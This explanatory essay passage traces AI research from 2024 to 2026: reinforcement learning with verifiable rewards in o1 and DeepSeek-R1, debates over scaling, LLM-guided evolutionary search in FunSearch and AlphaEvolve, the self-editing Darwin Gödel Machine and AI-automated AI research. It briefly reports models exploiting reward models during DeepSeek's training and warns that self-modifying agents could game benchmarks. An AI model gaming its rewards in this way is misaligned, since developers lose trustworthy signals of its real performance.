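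Some researchers also use deep learning to estimate what a scan can't show. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from partial maps of the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the network to detect motion in film clips, using gradient descent to set the unknown properties of each type of neuron. After training, many of the network's neurons responded like their counterparts in real flies, including cells that respond most strongly to movement in one direction. Training could have found a solution that real flies don't use, as it did for the fly with a worm's brain. The researchers therefore tested versions with altered wiring, or with excitation and inhibition assigned incorrectly, and found that the results depended strongly on getting both right.

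## 2024 to 2026: automatic rewards and the dispute over scaling

Human feedback can reward a convincing wrong answer, but for some tasks a program can check the answer instead. It can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run code on test cases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the model's reward on these checks, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to tune models for reasoning.

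OpenAI's release of o1 on 12 September 2024 drew wide attention to this kind of training. Before replying, o1 writes a long "chain of thought", in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to do this well. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave few details of the method but reported large gains on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%, or 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Scores rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied the computation used for reinforcement learning and as it gave the finished model longer to work, so developers had two new ways to improve results with more computation.

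### How R1-Zero learned

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that others could copy. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the imitation stage that InstructGPT had gone through. Its training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem, each with its working.
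2. A program gives each answer one reward if the result is correct and another if the working and result are in the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

The third step uses this formula:

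Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so only correctness matters, and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. If 15 answers are correct, each gets about 0.26 and the wrong one gets about −3.9. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

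Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the model's expected reward. The group average replaces that network and takes much less computation. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the false starts in a correct solution, so Minsky's credit assignment problem remains. The method works because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, a difference that becomes clear only over a great many answers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers.

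Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a vote among several answers. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. Some of the improvement came suddenly at training step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

However, R1-Zero's mathematical ability came partly from its pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues found that some of the web pages in that text included answers written by OpenAI's models.

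### Does this training create ability?

Like InstructGPT's rankings, these rewards carry very little information. At one bit per answer, 5.3 million answers provide at most about 660 kilobytes, while the model had already been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This again suggests that the tuning mostly drew out abilities the model had gained in pretraining. The evidence isn't conclusive, because AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games.

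Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. In a hypothetical test with two problems, a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving either one, so it scores 5% on a single attempt but will almost certainly solve both in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its score rises to 45% on a single attempt but falls to 50% with 128 attempts.

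Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better with few attempts, but the pretrained models overtook them with more. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its tuned version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the working behind the pretrained model's correct answers to 25 hard problems in another test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but had also made it lose some others. However, they tested fairly small models, and longer training might have given a different result.

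Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled what the model had seen by pretraining small networks on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On problems of the length covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in pretraining. Training on much harder problems didn't produce these gains, as the arithmetic above would suggest, since a group of 16 wrong answers provides no training signal. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to another kind of story when that kind made up 1% of the pretraining text, but not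 when it made up 0.1% or less.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a network to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then gave it problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine rules into shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. A network that only imitated its own successful answers also learned many invalid shortcuts, since an answer can be correct by luck despite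 an invalid step. The main result also held for a four-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits.

These findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning can build procedures that the pretrained model practically never produces, but only from steps the model can already perform and only when some attempts succeed. Most of the tests Yue and colleagues used were on material that pretraining had already covered well.

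### What human feedback still does

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was poor at general writing. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples to imitate, a reward for keeping to one language, and a further round of imitation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this further round used about 800,000 samples. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

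| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final round | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

The final round barely changed the mathematics and programming scores but greatly raised scores on the two tests of which answers users would prefer. DeepSeek used the reward models only for the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led the model to exploit them. Another DeepSeek model, not human labelers, provided the comparisons used to train the helpfulness model.

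*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes the field as divided in the same way, with automatic checks used for mathematics and logic and preference methods for open-ended requests. OpenAI's human raters had preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and programming, but not in some writing tasks. People still choose the problems and write the tests for the automatic checks.

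A correct result doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a second model could tell from the reasoning which answer it supported, and whether the reasoning actually influenced the answer. Both improved reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. It can help to reward these properties directly, or to check individual steps as Zhang and colleagues did, but someone has to be able to specify what good reasoning looks like.

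### What the systems had done by 2026

Many tests stopped being useful as models improved. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the best models did so well on two popular mathematics tests that their scores no longer distinguished them. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a test, so a high score may exaggerate how useful the model is on other tasks. Unsolved problems are a better guide because they have no published answers for a model to learn.

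*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists several recent results. OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Other systems proposed a Lean proof of a conjecture about quantum computers and possible refutations of a standard assumption about how hard some computing problems are. Outside mathematics, AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in less than two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux.

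These results vary in reliability. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem as written, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A proposed refutation in ordinary mathematical prose could contain an unnoticed error. The examples come mainly from mathematics and programming, where automatic checks work best, so they are much weaker evidence about what AI can do in management, medicine or writing.

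### Imitation and experience

Advocates of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton thinks language models are the wrong way to apply it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. In his view, an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, sees the consequences and adjusts. He argued that a language model in use has no goal and doesn't change in response to unexpected events. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually, just as other methods had overtaken programs built on human knowledge.

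Patel answered that imitation could provide a starting point for learning from experience, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from rewards. R1-Zero is a good example. Sutton replied that researchers who start with human knowledge have always got locked into it. He also rejected the comparison with children, who in his view learn mainly by trying things. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that no Arctic hunter could work out alone how to catch a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton accepted this but thought such learning was a thin layer on top of what humans share with squirrels.

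Patel later argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that predicting text is itself a form of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which run out but were still worth burning on the way to something better. He expected language models to reach general AI first and then build successors closer to Sutton's vision.

Automatic rewards address part of Sutton's objection, since they give a model a goal and a signal of whether it succeeded. But they do this only during training. After release, the model's parameters normally stay fixed, so it can use what it reads during a task but, unlike a new employee, doesn't keep learning from one task to the next.

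### An age of research

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also gave Patel an interview. He compared pretraining to evolution because both supply the abilities a learner starts with, although pretraining does so by imitating documents. Fortune (2025) reported that he put general AI at least a decade away and accused companies of exaggerating what their agents could do.

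Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, considered a similar comparison in a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*. He saw some resemblance but thought people learn far better than models do, and from far less data. A 15-year-old knows much less than a model but avoids mistakes the model makes. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, so Sutskever inferred that people simply have a better way of learning.

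Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with much larger computers. Text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. By Kaplan's formula, a hundred times the computation would lower the loss by about 21%. Sutskever also thought reinforcement learning was making models narrower. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then does worse in a career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. He suspected that companies were choosing training tasks with the published tests in mind, which would help explain why models scored so well but had so little economic effect.

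Sutskever later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025). Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage of text by learning from data they generate themselves. They estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Together, these increase effective computation about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. They still think the current approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade.

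### World models and the new companies

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to replace word prediction with a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how an action would change it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains his design, called JEPA. JEPA compresses a video scene into a more abstract summary and predicts that instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. An agent could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. A robot using one version moved objects it had not seen before, but such planning works only for short, specific tasks so far.

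Language models may already contain partial world models. Researchers trained a small one on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Another group trained transformers that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but found that the models' internal map of the city contained impossible routes, so a network can evidently predict well without an accurate model of its world.

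Investors have put substantial money into alternatives:

| Company | Led or founded by | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Undisclosed research into better learning | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind | Learning from experience without human data | Over $1 billion |
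| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | Models that generate interactive worlds | $1 billion |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

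This funding weakens the simplest lock-in argument, that nobody will pay for a rival approach. But the five companies in the table have raised little more than $6 billion in total. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent that much in under three days in the third quarter of 2026. World models also need data that is harder to collect than text. Some start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

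### Which objections have weakened

The results of 2026 count most heavily against the claim that language models can't produce anything new. Cao argues that they can only recombine what they have stored, and compares them to a net that has holes however densely you weave it. A model's proof of an open problem may well recombine known techniques, but so do many human proofs. Abdulsalam and colleagues showed that recombining familiar steps can make it possible to solve problems that were previously far out of reach.

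Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 has also weakened Sutskever's point about economic effects. But revenue doesn't show that the models can learn a new job the way a person does.

Sutton's main objection has held up better. When Patel pointed out that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions without learning about the physical world. More proofs therefore don't refute his objection. A model that kept learning from its work for months after release, without forgetting what it already knew, would be much stronger evidence against it.

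The gap in learning speed also remains. R1-Zero generated millions of practice answers before it could do well on an exam for teenagers. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which is scaling as hard as any laboratory, yet according to Transformer he puts the chance that general AI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50%.

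## 2025 and 2026: language models take up evolution and self-improvement

While some researchers argued about whether language models were enough, others used them to revive evolutionary search and self-improvement. In both cases, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the model the generator and the test the evaluator. The evaluator does the same job as the scoring step in Holland's genetic algorithm of 1975. The generator is new because it replaces random mutation with a model trained on a great deal of human-written code.

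### FunSearch

The loop first attracted wide attention with Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their test problems was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension (lines may wrap around the edges). On a flat three-by-three grid, the largest cap set has four points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 3⁸, or 6,561, points, and nobody can check all the possible sets.

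FunSearch worked on the problem like this:

1. The researchers write a program that adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The function that sets the priorities starts out trivial, giving every point the same number.
2. FunSearch shows a language model two earlier versions of this function, with the better one second, and asks for a third.
3. A computer runs the program with the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash or take too long.
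4. The new function goes into a database, from which FunSearch picks examples for the next prompt. It favours high scores and short programs.

The database consists of separate "islands", so that one early success can't take over the whole population. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island.

FunSearch used roughly a million samples from the model to find a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found one that large. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had understood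 the first result. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap between the two bounds remains.

FunSearch also improved on standard rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, which often leaves a gap too small to use. FunSearch's rules chose the fullest bin only if the item would almost fill it. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, FunSearch used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

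Both problems suit the method because a computer can score an answer quickly and the score can rise gradually. Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought theorem proving did not suit it because they saw no good way to score a partly successful proof. Friedberg's 1958 programs also lacked a good way to score partial success.

### Why informed changes beat random ones

Random edits also tend to break programs, as Lenat found when he tried to mutate heuristics. A year before FunSearch, Lehman, Jain and colleagues tried using a language model to make the mutations instead (*Evolution through Large Models*, 2022). Their model was trained on programmers' changes to code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the short descriptions the programmers wrote for each change. Given a program and a description such as "Small change", the model writes an edit that a person might have made.

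They compared the model with random mutation at repairing a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They introduced up to five bugs, first misnaming the four variables one at a time and then changing the two to a three. Random mutation did worse with each added bug, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five. The model could fix all five in one edit.

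If a random edit has a 1% chance of fixing any particular bug, its chance of fixing five at once is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the bugs are misnamed variables, a language model that recognises one will probably recognise the others, so its chances don't multiply this way. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution can't plan several parts together as a designer can, and a language model gives evolutionary search some of that ability.

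The model learned this ability from human programmers' code during pretraining, but evolution can still apply it to new kinds of programs. Lehman and colleagues started with one mediocre hand-written design for a simulated walking robot, a type of program the model had not seen in training. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working variants, which the researchers used to train a model to design robots for particular terrains.

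Informed mutation also has a weakness, because a model may keep proposing the same high-probability changes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies what happens when a model repeatedly edits a program with no selection among the results. In one example, the edits ended up alternating between two programs. A large, varied population like FunSearch's may help prevent this by continually giving the model different programs to edit.

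### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a much more capable successor, AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare it with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, with better results from better models |
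| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Testing each program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 tables in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 table is a 2 × 2 table of smaller tables, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but programmers can't apply those repeatedly to multiply larger tables.

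AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that uses gradient descent and improved it through 15 mutations, which changed the program's starting values, its error function and the noise it added. Gradient descent still did the numerical search, much as it had trained the evolved image classifiers of 2017 and 2018.

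Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, many of them open. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Finding out what to ask for may therefore take much longer than setting up a first attempt.

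AlphaEvolve's results at Google are easier to value. One is a formula for choosing which machine in a data centre should run a new job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and *m* the share of its free memory:

Score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs half the free processing power on each of two machines. On the first it also needs half the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On the second it needs a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The first machine scores higher because the job would use both its resources evenly. The second could run out of processing power while most of its memory sat idle. Google uses the formula in all its data centres and reports that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

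AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it depends on. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. An AI system thus helped to improve its own successors, but the possible gain from this operation was limited. The two figures imply that it took up roughly 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that, so AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts to improve.

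A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to help design the company's next AI chips. It also reported that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, a job that had taken people months. The company chose these examples to show the system at its best. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

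Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve needs evolution or whether a good model would do as well alone. They gave the model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on its earlier successes, and results got clearly worse on both problems they tried. Results also got worse when AlphaEvolve used only a small model, so the search needs both a good model and a record of what has worked.

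### Evolving billions of parameters

AlphaEvolve mutates code. The usual objection to evolutionary search is about a harder problem, setting the billions of parameters in a large network, where backpropagation gets far more information from each trial than mutation does.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues tuned pretrained language models with a version of the method OpenAI had tried on Atari games in 2017. They needed only 30 noisy copies of the model per step, even for models with billions of parameters. They reported that the method got better results than standard reinforcement learning, varied less between runs, and was less prone to exploiting mistakes in the reward.

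The result suggests that many different small changes to a pretrained model improve its score, so the search is much easier than the number of parameters implies. If the parameters were a billion independent directions and only one combination of them helped, thirty random directions would capture about √(30/1,000,000,000), or 0.02%, of the best one, and the search should be nearly impossible. Salimans and colleagues had suspected that smaller networks were also easier to search than their parameter counts implied.

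Backpropagation has less of an advantage at this stage because a model typically gets only one reward for a whole answer. Evolution strategies also need only forward passes, which saves memory.

Backpropagation keeps its full advantage in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues refuted the general claim that mutation can't handle billions of parameters, but they started from models that gradient descent had already trained, so their work doesn't show that mutation could have produced a language model from scratch.

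### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was supposed to change its own code after proving that the change would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Jeff Clune, who had argued for AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was one of the project's two senior researchers.

The machine starts with a coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. This agent had two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round goes as follows:

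1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to make the change, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents then get a larger test.
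5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agent could change its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps, but it could not change the archive, the rule for picking parents or the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose parameters stayed fixed. Lenat had protected a small part of EURISKO in a similar way.

The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing problems in existing Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Such gaps are common when researchers pick the best of many candidates on a small sample, because the winner has usually been a little lucky.

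The changes were sensible but ordinary. Later agents could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. The changes also improved results with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out which parts mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents' improvements couldn't make the editing better. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, each new agent replaced the last, so one bad change could hold back every later agent. The full system did better than both. Some ancestors of its best agent had scored worse than their parents, and an ordinary search for the highest score would have discarded them.

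The first comparison is some evidence of genuine self-improvement, since better agents seem to have made better changes. But the researchers assume that an agent that does well on programming tasks will also be good at redesigning itself, which may not always be true. An agent could also score higher on the benchmark while becoming less reliable in ways the benchmark doesn't measure, and then pass the fault on to its descendants.

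The fixed model limits how far the process can go. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite the code used to train the model, but they left this out because training is expensive. Even without model training, a run took about two weeks. The best agent did not match the leading commercial ones.

Later projects have loosened other restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's line of descendants is, rather than only by the agent's own score. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

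### How much AI research AI does

The largest AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, and have published several measures of how much the models contribute.

| Measure | Who made it | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | Share of the code added to Anthropic's software | Over 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 |
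| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, September 2026 | Whether a system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |

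The first measure counts code, which is only part of research, and a model can write a lot of code without choosing what to build. The second is closer to measuring the work of an AI researcher, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's "intern" still works on problems that people choose. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

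AI can do a large share of research work without making research much faster. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.05), so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, research would only double in speed. Anthropic has found that human review of Claude's code has become a bottleneck, and it has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

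Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are limited evidence, and the judges had their own answers in mind. Still, the results fit the experience with AlphaEvolve, where models were good at improving a program once somebody had found the right question and a way to score the answers.

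Automating research could eventually produce faster-than-exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues explain that in hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. If the first doubling took a year, the second six months, and each later one half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Real systems run into obstacles before that, and growth levels off. Genewein and colleagues think that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows when obstacles will make growth level off.

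### How this compares with seed AI

In these systems, as in the old idea of seed AI, programs help to improve the programs that come after them. Yudkowsky expected the process to begin with a crude mind whose parts a designer had planned, but it began with models that had already learned programming from millions of people. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve could not have made much progress without that knowledge.

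The forecast that a small team would be enough holds for the outer loop. Five researchers built the Darwin Gödel Machine, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But small teams can do this because they rent or download models that much larger organisations spent heavily to train. The quick imitation of AlphaEvolve also supports Hanson's view that useful methods spread, at least when their inventors publish them.

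Modest hardware has been enough only for small changes. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing time testing a single program. Testing a new way to train a language model may require training one, and a loop that learns by trial and error has to do this many times. Yudkowsky hoped that a good enough designer could replace most of these trials with reasoning. The 2025 systems rely on trials because their models can't yet predict which changes will work.

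The forecast about speed is the hardest to judge, because Yudkowsky expected a sudden acceleration only once a program could do its designers' work. Anthropic's index could provide a better test. If the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising but new models arrive no faster, something else, such as computing power or human review, is limiting the pace. If each generation of models shortens the time to the next by more than the last one did, self-improvement will have started to sustain itself.
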